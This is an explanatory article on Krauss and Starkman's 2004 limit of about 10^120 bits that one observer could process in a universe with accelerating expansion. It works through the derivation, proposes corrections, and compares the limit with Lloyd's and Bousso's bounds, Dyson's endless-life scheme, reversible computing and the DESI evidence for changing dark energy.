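# Krauss and Starkman's limit on total computation in an accelerating universe

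## What did Krauss and Starkman claim, and what physics does it rest on?

The Krauss-Starkman limit is an upper bound on the information that any one observer can process in the entire future of the universe. The cosmologists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman calculated it as about 1.35 × 10^120 bits in *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004). They assume nothing about technology beyond known physics, but they assume that the expansion of the universe is speeding up because of a cosmological constant, an energy of empty space whose density never changes. On that assumption, a civilization would eventually run out of energy to process more bits, however large a computer it built and however long it ran it.

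Both men worked at Case Western Reserve University in Cleveland. Krauss chaired the physics department there until 2005 and left for Arizona State University in 2008, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*. Starkman is a Distinguished University Professor of physics, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Glenn Starkman* page. Their three-page paper, *Universal Limits on Computation*, is dated 26 April 2004 on the preprint server, with a revision on 10 May and no journal reference. Its entry in the Astrophysics Data System, the standard index for astronomy, carries the note "submitted to Phys. Rev. Lett" (*Physical Review Letters*) but lists only the preprint, and a University of British Columbia bibliography lists it as unpublished. It seems that no journal published it. This matters less than it might, because the argument is short enough for anyone to rework and most of its ingredients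 come from well-established papers.

Krauss and Starkman's claim grew out of the 1998 discovery that the universe's expansion is accelerating, and out of their earlier article, *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (2000), in which they argued that conscious life cannot last forever.

### Expansion and the event horizon

Cosmologists describe the expansion with a single function of time, the scale factor a(t). When the scale factor doubles, the distance between any two far-apart galaxies doubles. (Galaxies that gravity binds together, like ours and its near neighbours, stay together.) The Hubble rate H is the fractional growth of the scale factor per unit of time. Its present value is around 70 kilometres per second per megaparsec, so a galaxy one megaparsec (3.26 million light-years) away recedes at around 70 kilometres per second, and a galaxy twice as far away recedes twice as fast. This is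 equal to 2.27 × 10^-18 per second, so large distances grow by about 7 per cent every billion years.

Gravity should slow the expansion of the universe, but in 1998 two teams of astronomers found that the expansion is speeding up. They observed Type Ia supernovae, exploding stars of nearly uniform brightness whose faintness indicates their distance. One team's paper, *Observational Evidence from Supernovae for an Accelerating Universe and a Cosmological Constant*, added ten distant supernovae to make a sample of 16. The astronomer Alexei Filippenko writes in *Einstein's Biggest Blunder?* that the distant supernovae were about 25 per cent fainter than they would look in a universe containing only matter, at 30 per cent of the density that makes space flat. They were also about 15 per cent fainter than they would look if the universe had expanded at a constant rate, which meant they were too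 far away for the expansion to have been slowing.

Dark energy is the name for whatever makes the expansion speed up. Physicists classify the possibilities by w, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density. The simplest is a cosmological constant, for which w is exactly -1. Matter's density falls eightfold each time the scale factor doubles, while a cosmological constant's density stays the same, so the cosmological constant eventually accounts for almost all the energy density. In a flat universe, Einstein's equations make the square of H proportional to the total energy density, so H becomes nearly constant. The scale factor then grows almost exponentially, with a(t) ≈ a₀e^(Ht). A universe with exactly constant H and exponential growth is called a de Sitter universe, after the astronomer Willem de Sitter, and ours approaches it if dark energy is a cosmological constant.

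Exponential expansion limits what can ever reach an observer. A galaxy at distance d recedes at speed Hd, which equals the speed of light c when d is c/H. In a universe whose expansion is slowing, H falls and c/H grows, so light from a galaxy receding faster than c can eventually start to approach us, but this never happens if H is constant. Measured in today's distances, light that leaves a galaxy now covers less distance each year because space keeps expanding. After a time t it has covered (c/H)(1 − e^(−Ht)), which never exceeds c/H, so nothing that happens from now on in a galaxy beyond that distance can affect us. This boundary is called the event horizon, and for H = 70 km/s per megaparsec it is 1.32 × 10^26 metres away, or 14 billion light-years.

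Other estimates of the horizon distance differ mostly because they use different values of H. The *Modave Lecture Notes on de Sitter Space & Holography* (2023) give about 16 billion light-years, and Krauss and Starkman used 18 billion in 2000. Matter still contributes to the expansion today, so H will keep falling. If dark energy makes up 70 per cent of the total energy density, H will settle near 59 and the horizon near 17 billion light-years. Strictly, the sphere at c/H is an event horizon only in de Sitter space, as *Cosmological horizons radiate* (2020) points out. For simplicity, the 2004 paper assumes that the expansion is purely exponential from today onwards, and it uses H = 70.

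An observer would see galaxies gradually redden and fade as they approach the horizon, rather than suddenly disappear. Krauss and Starkman estimated that in roughly 150 billion years the expansion will stretch light from everything outside our local supercluster of galaxies by a factor of more than 5,000, and by the same factor again in each 150 billion years after that. The expansion therefore makes distant matter both invisible and useless as fuel.

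### Why the horizon has a temperature

In 1977 Gary Gibbons and Stephen Hawking showed that an observer in a de Sitter universe detects thermal radiation, much as an observer near a black hole does. Roughly, this happens because quantum fields fluctuate even in empty space, and their fluctuations on one side of the horizon match those on the other. The observer can measure only the near side, and without their matching partners, those fluctuations look random in the way that heat does. *Cosmological quantum entanglement* (2012) describes the same result using a freely drifting particle detector, which responds as though it sat in a warm bath. If two such detectors move past each other, each responds as though the bath were at rest relative to it, which would not happen in an ordinary gas of radiation.

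The horizon temperature is ħH/2πk, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant (1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds) and k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), which converts temperature into energy. With H at 2.27 × 10^-18 per second, the temperature is 2.8 × 10^-30 kelvin. The eventual, lower H would make it 2.3 × 10^-30 kelvin. *Hawking radiation* (2025) argues that the physically relevant temperature is twice Gibbons and Hawking's ħH/2πk, which would halve the Krauss-Starkman limit without changing its order of magnitude.

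The microwave background, the radiation left over from the Big Bang, is at 2.7 kelvin, about 10^30 times the horizon temperature. But the background cools as space stretches, and under exponential expansion it drops below the horizon temperature after about a trillion years. The horizon temperature stays constant, so from then on it is the coldest that a computer's surroundings will ever get. Isabelle Dumé (2004), in *Accelerating universe will limit technology*, a news report for *Physics World*, rightly noted that theory predicts this minimum if there is a cosmological constant. If H kept falling towards zero, the horizon temperature would fall with it.

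The radiation can't serve as a source of useful energy either. Krauss and Starkman explained in 2000 that a cold object will warm up in it, but that cooling the object beforehand takes more useful energy than the warming gives back.

Gibbons and Hawking also assigned the horizon an entropy, which is proportional to its area. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with what an observer can see. *How greedy is the Universe?* (2026) estimates that the entropy of our universe's horizon will level off at about 3.1 × 10^122 k. Everything inside the horizon has far less entropy. *Dark Energy, Anthropic Selection Effects, Entropy and Life* (2010) puts the largest contribution, from supermassive black holes, at about 10^103 k. One bit corresponds to an entropy of k ln 2, so the horizon entropy amounts to 4.5 × 10^122 bits. Krauss and Starkman's limit on computation is some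 300 times smaller than this because they consider only what an observer can gather and use.

### What a bit costs, and how fast it can change

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information requires a minimum amount of energy. Suppose a memory cell holds either 0 or 1, and a machine resets it to 0 whatever it held before, so that two possible states become one. The underlying laws of physics never merge states in this way, so the difference between the two must be carried into something else, normally as heat in the surroundings. The minimum energy, called the Landauer limit, is kT ln 2 for each bit at temperature T. At room temperature this is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. At the horizon temperature it is 2.6 × 10^-53 joules, so one joule could erase 3.8 × 10^52 bits.

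Cooling a computer below the temperature of its surroundings does not reduce the minimum energy needed for each erasure. The colder computer gives off less heat per erasure, but a refrigerator must then pump that heat into the warmer surroundings. Even an ideal refrigerator needs enough work to bring the total back up to kT ln 2, where T is the temperature of the surroundings.

Critics of Landauer's principle, according to *Maxwell's Demon* (2026), complain that it has no independent proof and that its defenders either assume the second law of thermodynamics or offer particular examples. Charles Bennett, the IBM physicist who did most to develop the idea, largely concedes the point in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (2011), where he says the principle is in a sense a straightforward consequence or restatement of the second law. It is still a sound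 basis for a limit on future computing, because anyone who could violate the second law would have no energy problem.

A separate limit applies to the speed of computation. In *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a physical system takes at least h/4E to pass from one state to another that a measurement could reliably tell apart from the first, where h is Planck's constant and E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level. Since h is 2πħ, the Margolus-Levitin bound can also be written as a maximum rate of 2E/πħ, which is 6 × 10^33 operations a second for one joule. Krauss and Starkman use this rate, which applies to a system alternating between two states. A system passing through a long sequence of different states can go only half as fast, at 3 × 10^33 operations a second.

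### Stored, operated on, erased

"Processing" bits can refer to storage, operations or erasures, which have different limits. The number of bits a machine can store depends on how many distinguishable states it has. Operations change the machine's state, and erasures are operations that destroy information. A one-bit memory that flips a billion times has stored one bit and performed a billion operations, but it has erased nothing, since each flip can be undone. Resetting it afterwards, whatever it holds, is one erasure. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Seth Lloyd distinguished storage from operations: energy limits a device's speed, and the number of its degrees of freedom (the independent ways in which it can vary) limits the amount of information it can handle. Bennett worked on the distinction between operations and erasures. *The physics of forgetting* gives an everyday example: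 copying data can in principle use no energy, but wiping it always uses some.

The difference becomes large when time is unlimited. The Margolus-Levitin bound limits a computer's speed according to its energy, but doesn't require that energy to be used up. A joule kept in a computer permits 6 × 10^33 operations every second, so after about 200 billion years the total exceeds the 3.8 × 10^52 erasures that the same joule could power at the horizon temperature, and it keeps growing. The bound therefore doesn't limit the total for a computer that runs forever, and Krauss and Starkman use it only for distant machines that must finish before they lose contact with home.

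Their headline figure, 1.35 × 10^120 bits, comes from the other limit. They divide the energy that an observer could collect, about 3.5 × 10^67 joules, by kT ln 2 at the horizon temperature. They describe kT ln 2 as the least energy lost in sending a bit down a channel with noise temperature T, and speak of information "processed". But the same amount is Landauer's minimum for erasing a bit, and on Bennett's account a machine has to dissipate it only when it discards information. Strictly, then, the figure is the number of bits that an observer has enough energy to erase.

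Krauss and Starkman argue that an observer can collect only a finite amount of energy, because exponential expansion carries the rest out of reach. Erasing each bit takes at least kT ln 2 of that energy, and the horizon temperature keeps this minimum above zero.

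## How is the figure of 10^120 bits derived, and how does it compare with Lloyd's?

To find how much energy one observer could collect, Krauss and Starkman imagine an almost perfect collection system. Self-replicating machines leave home today in every direction at nearly the speed of light. Wherever they find matter, they build equipment that turns all of it into radiation and beams the radiation home. Krauss and Starkman suggest squeezing the matter into tiny black holes, which would evaporate in about 10^-43 seconds. Ordinary reactions can't convert whole atoms into radiation because they preserve the total number of protons and neutrons, but an evaporating black hole doesn't have to. The machines send radiation rather than matter because the expansion of the universe reduces the kinetic energy of slow-moving matter faster than it reduces the energy of light.

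### Half the horizon distance

Light that leaves home today can never cover more than c/H, measured in today's distances. The outward trip and the return beam must together fit within this distance, so the machines can send energy home only from distances up to c/2H, or 7 billion light-years for H = 70. A sphere of half the radius has an eighth of the volume, so seven-eighths of the matter now inside the horizon is useless to the observer at home.

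The same rule holds in the universe's real expansion history, in which matter still slows the expansion a little. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, puts the greatest distance that light leaving today can reach at 16.6 billion light-years. Colonists travelling at almost the speed of light can still signal home from half that distance. At v times the speed of light, the fraction is v/(1 + v). Machines travelling at half the speed of light could therefore send energy home from only a third of the maximum distance, and would have about 30 per cent as much matter to work with as machines travelling at almost the speed of light. At a fifth of the speed of light, they would have under 4 per cent as much.

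Waiting also reduces the amount of matter that the machines can use. In a de Sitter universe the horizon stays at the same distance while matter thins out, so the usable amount falls by nearly a fifth every billion years.

The expansion also weakens the radiation on its way back. Let x = HR/c, the matter's present distance as a fraction of the horizon distance. The universe's scale factor will have grown by a factor of 1/(1 − x) when the machines reach the matter, and by 1/(1 − 2x) when their radiation returns. Light's energy is inversely proportional to the scale factor, so the fraction that arrives is (1 − 2x)/(1 − x). This is two-thirds for matter at a quarter of the horizon distance, one-third at four-tenths, and zero at half.

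### From energy to bits

Adding up the contributions from every shell of matter out to a distance R, Krauss and Starkman obtain

E = (4π/3) R³ Ω_m ρ_c (1 − HR/c)³,

where ρ_c is the total energy density of the universe and Ω_m is the share of it that is matter, about 0.3. (The prefactor is 4π/3 in Krauss and Starkman's original PDF, though some text conversions show 4π/2, which would not lead to their result.) The expression reaches its maximum at R = c/2H, where R³ and the bracket each contribute a factor of 1/8. In a flat universe ρ_c is 3H²c²/8πG, with G the gravitational constant, so the energy inside the whole horizon is c^5/2GH, or 8 × 10^69 joules. The harvest is then

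E = Ω_m c^5/(128GH).

Krauss and Starkman calculate this to be about 3.5 × 10^67 joules. It is 1/64 of the energy of the matter within the horizon. They call it 1/64 of the total energy there, but that total would include dark energy, which the machines can't harvest.

Dividing this energy by kT ln 2 at the horizon temperature, ħH/2πk, gives

N = πΩ_m c^5/(64ħGH² ln 2),

which is the Krauss-Starkman limit of 1.35 × 10^120 bits. H appears squared because it enters twice. A slower expansion would let the observer collect more energy, and it would also make each bit cheaper. The algebra is correct. With H = 70 and Ω_m = 0.3 the formula gives 1.42 × 10^120, so the published number seems to assume a matter share closer to 0.28.

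Krauss and Starkman say that a second method gives precisely the same value. They take the largest entropy S that the collected energy could have at the horizon temperature and convert it into bits. Their paper gives the conversion as I = S ln 2, but with S in units of Boltzmann's constant it should be S/ln 2. The printed formula would give less than half their answer, so the error is presumably in the writing and not in the calculation. The second method adds little support to the first, because the entropy of energy E at temperature T is E/T, so both methods divide energy by temperature.

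The collected energy is equivalent to the mass of 2 × 10^20 Suns, which would collapse into a black hole if the observer gathered it within a radius of about 60 million light-years. Using the energy as it arrives would avoid this but sacrifice most of the possible computation, since each bit takes more energy to process until the microwave background has cooled to the horizon temperature. The "central" computer would therefore have to be larger than a supercluster of galaxies. These difficulties make the limit impractical to reach, but they don't invalidate it as an upper bound.

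### Two corrections to the energy

The sum over shells contains a more substantial mistake. By the time the machines reach a shell, expansion has reduced its density by a factor of (1 − x)³ and increased its volume by the same factor, so it still contains the same amount of matter. Krauss and Starkman include the fall in density but keep the volume at its present value. Their integral therefore includes only 42 per cent of the matter at a quarter of the horizon distance, and only an eighth at half the distance.

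If the matter in each shell is conserved, the fraction of the horizon's matter energy that gets home is

3∫x²(1 − 2x)/(1 − x) dx, from x = 0 to x = 1/2.

This equals 17/8 − 3 ln 2, or about 0.046, instead of 1/64, or about 0.016. The correction raises the limit by a factor of 2.9, to about 4 × 10^120 bits. It comes from reworking the integral and is not in Krauss and Starkman's paper.

Krauss and Starkman make the other correction themselves. They replace the assumption of purely exponential expansion with an approximate allowance for matter, which raises the energy by a factor of (1/Ω_Λ³)(1 − 3Ω_m/4Ω_Λ), where Ω_m and Ω_Λ are the shares of matter and dark energy in the total energy density. For shares of 30 and 70 per cent, the factor is about 2. They don't apply it to their figure of 10^120 bits.

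A numerical calculation can include both effects and the slightly lower horizon temperature that the universe will eventually reach. For the same 30 and 70 per cent shares, it gives about 1.6 × 10^68 joules and 7 × 10^120 bits. The published limit of 1.35 × 10^120 bits is therefore probably about five times too low on its own assumptions. The difference is unimportant for most purposes, but only the limit's order of magnitude is reliable.

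### Computing on the spot

Beaming energy home loses much of it to redshift. Krauss and Starkman also consider leaving the matter where it is, building computers out of it, and sending home only the answers. This avoids the loss, but each computer must send its answers before expansion carries it out of contact.

A computer at a fraction x of the horizon distance has a time of H^-1 ln[(1 − x)/x] between the machines' arrival and the last moment at which a message can still get home. At a tenth of the horizon distance this is 31 billion years, and at a quarter it is 15 billion. At half the distance it is zero. Krauss and Starkman multiply each computer's time by its maximum speed under the Margolus-Levitin bound and add up the results. The total is

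(Ω_m ρ_c c³/ħH⁴) × [(2/15) ln 2 − 17/720],

or about 1.6 × 10^119 operations.

They put this at about a sixth of what the central computer can process, assuming that each operation processes roughly one bit. They get a sixth because they leave the ln 2 out of the central figure, and including it brings the ratio closer to a ninth. The distributed and central sums undercount matter in the same way, and correcting both hardly changes the ratio.

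A larger difficulty is that the central figure counts bit erasures, while the distributed figure counts operations. The outlying computers also have to finish while the universe is still comparatively warm, when each erasure takes more energy. All the matter within half the horizon distance holds about 3 × 10^68 joules. At today's background temperature of 2.7 kelvin, that is enough for about 10^91 erasures, and at a tenth of that temperature it is enough for only 10^92. The distributed network could reach 10^119 operations only if almost none of them erased a bit. For computing that does erase bits, collecting the energy centrally and waiting for the universe to cool allows at least 10^28 times as many erasures.

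### The horizon's own entropy

Before Krauss and Starkman, Bousso argued in *Positive Vacuum Energy and the N-bound* that in any universe with a positive cosmological constant Λ, the entropy an observer can ever observe is at most 3π/Λ in Planck units (c = G = ħ = k = 1), or about 10^122.

Bousso argues that an experiment that begins at one event and ends at another can use only the region that the first event can influence and from which signals can reach the second. Bousso calls this region a causal diamond. Any entropy outside it is irrelevant to the experiment. Bousso combines two limits on the entropy inside the diamond to show that this entropy can't exceed 3π/Λ, the horizon entropy of an empty de Sitter universe.

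The horizon entropy is πc^5/(ħGH² ln 2) bits, which is 3.0 × 10^122 for H = 70. By the formula for N, the Krauss-Starkman limit is exactly Ω_m/64 times this number, or roughly 1/200 of it. The published limit is nearer to 1/300 of the entropy of the larger horizon that the universe will eventually have. With both corrections to the energy, the limit rises to about 1/60 of that larger horizon's entropy.

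*Landauer erasure and horizon information in an expanding universe* (Vakili 2026) shows why the relation is this simple. The number of bits in the horizon entropy, multiplied by the energy needed to erase one bit at the horizon temperature, equals c^5/2GH, the total energy inside the horizon. An observer who could use all of that energy for erasures could therefore erase as many bits as the horizon entropy contains. Krauss and Starkman's observer has only the matter's share of it, Ω_m, and collects 1/64 of that. Vakili warns against reading more into the equality, which follows algebraically from the definitions. In particular, nobody has shown that a horizon can serve as a memory.

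Gurses (2026), in *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales*, uses Bousso's bound to cap the irreversible operations possible within one horizon at about 5 × 10^122. This limit is compatible with Krauss and Starkman's much lower one because it is based on how much entropy the region can hold, not on whether anyone could gather enough energy to produce that much. Both limits hold only if the cosmological constant lasts. Profumo, Colombo-Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *A New Census of the Universe's Entropy*, calculate the horizon's present entropy as 2.99 × 10^122 k and note that the horizon might not exist if dark energy decayed.

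### Lloyd's figure for the past

Two years before Krauss and Starkman's paper, Seth Lloyd of MIT found in *Computational capacity of the universe* that the universe can have performed no more than about 10^120 operations on 10^90 bits since the Big Bang.

The number of operations follows from the Margolus-Levitin bound. A system of energy E can perform roughly E/ħ operations a second. In a universe of age t, light has had time to cross a region of volume about (ct)³, so for a mass density ρ the region's energy is about ρc²(ct)³. Dividing by ħ and multiplying by the age gives ρc^5t⁴/ħ operations. The universe's density is close to the critical value, about 1/Gt², at which matter alone would just barely keep expanding forever. Substituting this gives

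t²c^5/Għ = (t/t_P)²,

where t_P is the Planck time, 5.4 × 10^-44 seconds, the scale at which gravitational and quantum effects become equally important. The count grows as the square of the age because, as time passes, more matter comes into view and all of it has had longer to compute.

Lloyd deliberately ignores factors such as 2π, and their combined effect is significant. For an age of 10^10 years and his density of 10^-27 kilograms per cubic metre, the first formula gives 2 × 10^119 and the second gives 3 × 10^121. His 10^120 is a round number between them.

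Lloyd counts bits by imagining all the matter turned into radiation, the state with the most entropy. The number of bits is then the number of operations to the power of three-quarters, or 10^90. Storing that many bits would use every degree of freedom of every particle, and each bit could have flipped 10^30 times on average. If gravity can store information too, the maximum depends on the region's surface area in Planck units and rises to about 10^120 bits. Lloyd stresses that this second figure is provisional until physicists have a full quantum theory of gravity.

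Krauss and Starkman call it interesting that their figure for the future is comparable to Lloyd's for the past. The figures are similar because both calculations start from the energy within a distance of about c/H, which is proportional to c^5/GH. Lloyd multiplies this energy by the age of the universe, which is currently close to 1/H, and divides by ħ. Krauss and Starkman divide it by Landauer's minimum energy per bit at the horizon temperature, which is proportional to ħH. Both results are therefore proportional to c^5/ħGH², which is 6.7 × 10^121 today. Lloyd also derives the same expression for the number of operations possible within a de Sitter horizon in a time of 1/H, but he applies it to inflation, the burst of exponential expansion thought to have preceded the hot Big Bang.

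The agreement has little significance for computing because the two numbers measure different things. Lloyd's is the number of operations by all the matter in view, whether or not the results could ever be brought together. Krauss and Starkman's is the number of erasures for which a single observer can supply the energy. The agreement disappears if erasures are counted in Lloyd's case and operations in Krauss and Starkman's. All the matter now within the horizon has enough energy for only about 10^92 erasures at today's background temperature, and for fewer when the universe was hotter. The number of future operations has no finite limit. Sivanandam (2010), in *A Computational Anthropic Principle*, draws the same conclusion about de Sitter space, where the rate of operations is irrelevant because time is unlimited but the number of bits is finite.

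The agreement also depends on the date, because Lloyd's count grows with time while the cosmological constant fixes Bousso's bound. Aaronson and Ambainis, in *Quantum Search of Spatial Regions*, point out that the two are close now only because we live in a transitional era, when matter and the cosmological constant both contribute substantially to the universe's energy. Lloyd's bound was tighter when matter dominated, and Bousso's will be tighter in the far future.

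A commenter on *Moore's Law*, a blog post about Krauss and Starkman's preprint, noted that Lloyd and Bousso already had such bounds and asked: "Do Krauss and Starkman add anything new?" The commenter is evidently Scott Aaronson, since he mentions writing that paper with Andris Ambainis. Another commenter replied that Krauss and Starkman's method was slightly different, because they add up the accessible energy, subtract the redshift losses and work out how much energy computing takes at the horizon temperature.

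That difference accounts for a factor of about 300 between Krauss and Starkman's limit and Bousso's bound, or about 60 after the corrections. Exceeding Bousso's bound would mean overturning a general claim about entropy and gravity, whereas Krauss and Starkman's limit would fail if an observer found more energy or a way to use less of it per bit. The second reply suggested that a civilization able to convert dark energy into matter or radiation could do this by altering the expansion.

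## Could endless life or changing dark energy escape the limit?

Krauss and Starkman's limit contradicts an earlier calculation by the physicist Freeman Dyson. In *Time Without End* (1979), Dyson argued that life could think forever on a finite store of energy if it kept slowing down as the universe cooled. He expected the temperature of space to fall towards absolute zero, and he wrote two decades before astronomers discovered that the universe's expansion is speeding up.

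### Dyson's scheme

Dyson assumed that consciousness depends on the structure of a brain and not on its material, so future life could rebuild itself to run at lower temperatures. According to his scaling hypothesis, if all the energies in a creature and the temperature of its surroundings fall by the same factor, the creature has the same experiences, slowed by that factor. Subjective time, measured in moments of consciousness, therefore passes at a rate proportional to the temperature T.

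Each moment of consciousness also produces a fixed amount of entropy, which Dyson used as a measure of complexity. A human gives off about 200 watts at 300 kelvin and has roughly one such moment a second, which is about 10^23 bits per moment. Dyson's figure for all of humanity was 10^33 bits. The energy needed to discard this entropy is proportional to the temperature T, and so is the rate of moments, so power use is proportional to T². A society that halves its temperature thinks half as fast on a quarter of the power, so it gets twice as many moments from each joule.

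The society can't rely on cooling alone, because it has to radiate its waste heat. Dyson showed that the most power a given number of electrons can radiate falls as T³. The society's heat output falls only as T², so below some temperature it would overheat. His solution was hibernation. The society would sleep part of the time while its radiators kept working, and the fraction of time it spent awake would fall in proportion to T.

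Suppose T falls with time as t^-p. Subjective time is then proportional to the integral of t^(-2p), and energy use to the integral of t^(-3p). Subjective time is infinite if p is at most 1/2, and energy use is finite if p is above 1/3, so any p that meets both conditions gives endless life on finite energy. Dyson chose 3/8 and calculated that a society as complex as humanity would need 6 × 10^37 erg, or 6 × 10^30 joules. He compared this with the energy the Sun radiates in eight hours, but the Sun actually radiates that much in about four and a half.

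The scheme works only if the surroundings cool at least as fast as the society does. In a universe containing only matter they would, because the microwave background would cool as t^(-2/3). With a cosmological constant, they stop cooling at the horizon temperature of about 3 × 10^-30 kelvin. A society that started at 300 kelvin today and followed Dyson's schedule would reach this temperature after about 10^95 years. From then on, each moment would take as much energy as the one before, so a finite energy supply would last for a finite number of moments. If each moment uses 10^33 bits, the Krauss-Starkman limit allows about 10^87 moments. More hibernation wouldn't help, because it would no longer reduce the energy needed for the next moment.

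### Does endless life fail in every universe?

In their 2000 article, Krauss and Starkman claimed much more broadly that life can't last forever in any expanding universe, with or without a cosmological constant. Part of their case is that a hibernating society needs an alarm clock, which uses energy and gives off heat, so it faces the same kind of minimum temperature as the society. The clock also contains a finite number of particles, so a thermal or quantum fluctuation will eventually break it, with nobody awake to repair it. Good engineering could delay this failure for an extremely long time but couldn't prevent it.

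Their most general argument is about quantum states. A computer that gives off heat ends each step with less energy than it had before, so infinitely many steps would require infinitely many energy states, each lower than the last. No finite system has such a sequence of states. Every finite system has a lowest state, with a gap above it, and can't give off any more heat once it gets there.

Dyson (2001), in *Is Life Analog or Digital?*, accepted this argument for digital life, which stores information in discrete states and freezes when the temperature falls far below the energy gap between them. But he denied that it applies to analog life, which uses continuous quantities such as positions. His example was the Black Cloud from Fred Hoyle's novel, a living cloud of dust grains that interact through electric and magnetic forces. Such a cloud would expand as it cooled, and the number of quantum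 states available to each grain would grow as the three-halves power of the cloud's size, so the cloud would never run out of states.

This is a reasonable answer to the argument about states, but it doesn't help if the temperature can't fall below some minimum. An analog device needs as much energy as a digital one to get rid of a given amount of entropy at the horizon temperature. The cloud also couldn't expand forever, because beyond a certain size the accelerating expansion would pull it apart.

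Dyson's 1979 proposal for an endlessly growing memory has a similar problem. He suggested storing information in quantities such as the angle between two stars, which future life could measure to more and more digits as the universe expanded. With a cosmological constant, distant stars disappear from view, and noise at a constant temperature limits how many digits anyone can read. Dyson's reply therefore allows endless life only in a universe that keeps cooling.

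### Computing without erasing

Reversible computation is a more serious gap in the Krauss-Starkman limit, which counts erasures. A reversible computer can undo every step, so it doesn't have to erase anything. Running it slowly enough can also make the energy lost in each step arbitrarily small.

Krauss and Starkman argue that a civilization can collect only a finite amount of matter, so its memory is finite too. Once the memory is full, the civilization must erase data before it can record a new observation or start a new calculation. Without erasing anything, it can only rearrange the data it already has. They grant that "an existence, even nirvana" might be possible without erasure, but they don't think this could sensibly be called life.

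Finite memory limits a reversible computer to a finite number of different things, but that number can be far more than 10^120. A memory of n bits has 2^n possible states, and a reversible computer can pass through all of them before it repeats. Only 400 bits are needed for more than 10^120 states. New calculations also need less erasure than Krauss and Starkman suggest. Charles Bennett showed that a reversible computer can copy out its answer and then run the calculation backwards, which clears its working space without erasing anything, so only the answers it keeps continue to take up memory.

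Errors are a better reason to expect a finite total. Over an unlimited time, some bits will flip by accident. To correct them, the computer must record which bits flipped and later erase that record to make room for the next one. If a small fraction ε of steps go wrong, the computer must erase roughly ε log₂(1/ε) bits per step. With one error in every 10^15 steps, the energy for 10^120 erasures would allow around 10^133 steps. Any constant error rate above zero gives a finite total, but the total depends on the rate, and it isn't clear how low physics would allow the rate to go.

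Krauss and Starkman also object that reversible computing requires contact with a heat bath, and that a computer will eventually stop receiving photons from the microwave background. This objection is weaker in a universe with a cosmological constant, because the horizon radiation never becomes more dilute. But its typical wavelength is longer than the horizon distance, so a small machine would hardly interact with it.

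The 10^120 figure therefore limits thought and computation in general only if they must erase roughly one bit per step, as ordinary computers do and as Dyson's scaling hypothesis in effect assumes.

### If dark energy isn't constant

The horizon temperature has a permanent floor only if H stops falling. Freese and Kinney (2002), in *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe*, worked out what happens to Dyson's scheme if w is constant but slightly above -1. The expansion still accelerates as long as w is below -1/3, but H now obeys

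dH/dt = −(3/2)(1 + w)H²,

so at late times H = 2/[3(1 + w)t]. The horizon temperature falls as 1/t, which is faster than Dyson's scheme needs, so endless life on finite energy becomes possible again. Even w = -0.99 is enough, although the temperature would take roughly a trillion years to halve.

The Krauss-Starkman limit disappears in this case even without Dyson's assumptions about life. Vakili finds that the minimum energy for erasing a bit at the horizon temperature also falls as 1/t. A civilization could then spend its energy at a rate that falls as 1/t² and erase bits at a rate proportional to 1/t, so the total number of erasures would grow without limit. Physicists disagree about the temperature of a changing horizon, but the alternative formula that Vakili discusses differs only by a constant factor when w is constant, so the conclusion is the same.

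Freese and Kinney also consider quintessence, a hypothetical field whose energy slowly changes and drives the acceleration. If the field's potential energy is proportional to its strength raised to the power n, Dyson's scheme works for n below -2. They answer the argument about quantum states by arguing that the size of the horizon sets the lowest energy available, so a growing horizon keeps making lower states available. They call this speculative and say it isn't clear that such a system counts as finite.

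Memory remains finite in all these cases because accelerating expansion carries away the material needed to build more memory. An immortal individual would have to keep forgetting. Freese and Kinney conclude that life may be immortal even though individuals are not.

Barrow and Hervik, in *Indefinite Information Processing in Ever-expanding Universes*, expected quintessence to end information processing just as a cosmological constant does. They looked for an energy source that never runs out and found one in universes that expand at slightly different rates in different directions. Light travelling along different axes cools by different amounts in these universes, and a machine can run on the temperature difference. Accelerating expansion smooths out these differences too quickly to power a machine forever. This doesn't refute Freese and Kinney's scheme, which stretches out a finite store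 of energy and needs no new supply.

If w is below -1, dark energy becomes denser as space expands, so the horizon shrinks and its temperature rises. Krauss and Starkman found that the limit is then much stricter than with a cosmological constant, and that it is better to compute early. For w = -1.2, computers that work where the matter already is can outperform a central computer by a factor of up to 10^10. If w stayed at -1.2, the expansion would tear even atoms apart about 56 billion years from now.

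### The evidence that dark energy is changing

Until 2024 the observations fitted a cosmological constant well. The main evidence against one comes from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps millions of galaxies. Sound waves in the early universe left galaxies with a slightly preferred spacing, and DESI uses this spacing as a ruler to measure how far away galaxies are. Cosmologists combine its distances with supernovae and the microwave background, and usually fit them with the formula

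w = w₀ + w_a(1 − a),

where a is the scale factor, equal to 1 today. A cosmological constant has w₀ = -1 and w_a = 0.

DESI's second data release, in 2025, used 14 million galaxies. Lahav and Shah (2026), in *ΛCDM in a courtroom*, report that these data, combined with only the microwave background, differ from a cosmological constant at 3.1σ. Adding supernovae from the Dark Energy Survey raised this to 4.2σ. If dark energy were constant, chance would produce a deviation that large about once in 37,000 tries. Improved supernova analyses have since lowered the significance. The first three results in the table come from Lahav and Shah's compilation. The fourth comes from Tucker (2026), in *Supernovae Unite*, which merges two of the main samples into a consistent set of 2,884 supernovae.

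| Supernovae combined with DESI and the microwave background | w₀ (w today) | w_a | Deviation from a cosmological constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Energy Survey, original analysis | -0.75 | -0.86 | 4.2σ |
| Union3.1 | -0.72 | -0.95 | 3.4σ |
| Dark Energy Survey, recalibrated ("Dovekie") | -0.80 | -0.72 | 3.2σ |
| Unite | -0.86 | -0.60 | 2.5σ or 3.1σ, depending on the method |

None of these reaches 5σ, the usual standard for a discovery in physics. Lahav and Shah note that 3.2σ corresponds to odds of only about 5 to 1 in favour of changing dark energy in a Bayesian comparison of the two models. The result also varies with analysts' choices. Wang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Study of dynamical dark energy using DESI DR2 BAO, CMB, and Type*, tried five formulas for w with three supernova samples and got results from 2.1σ to 3.7σ.

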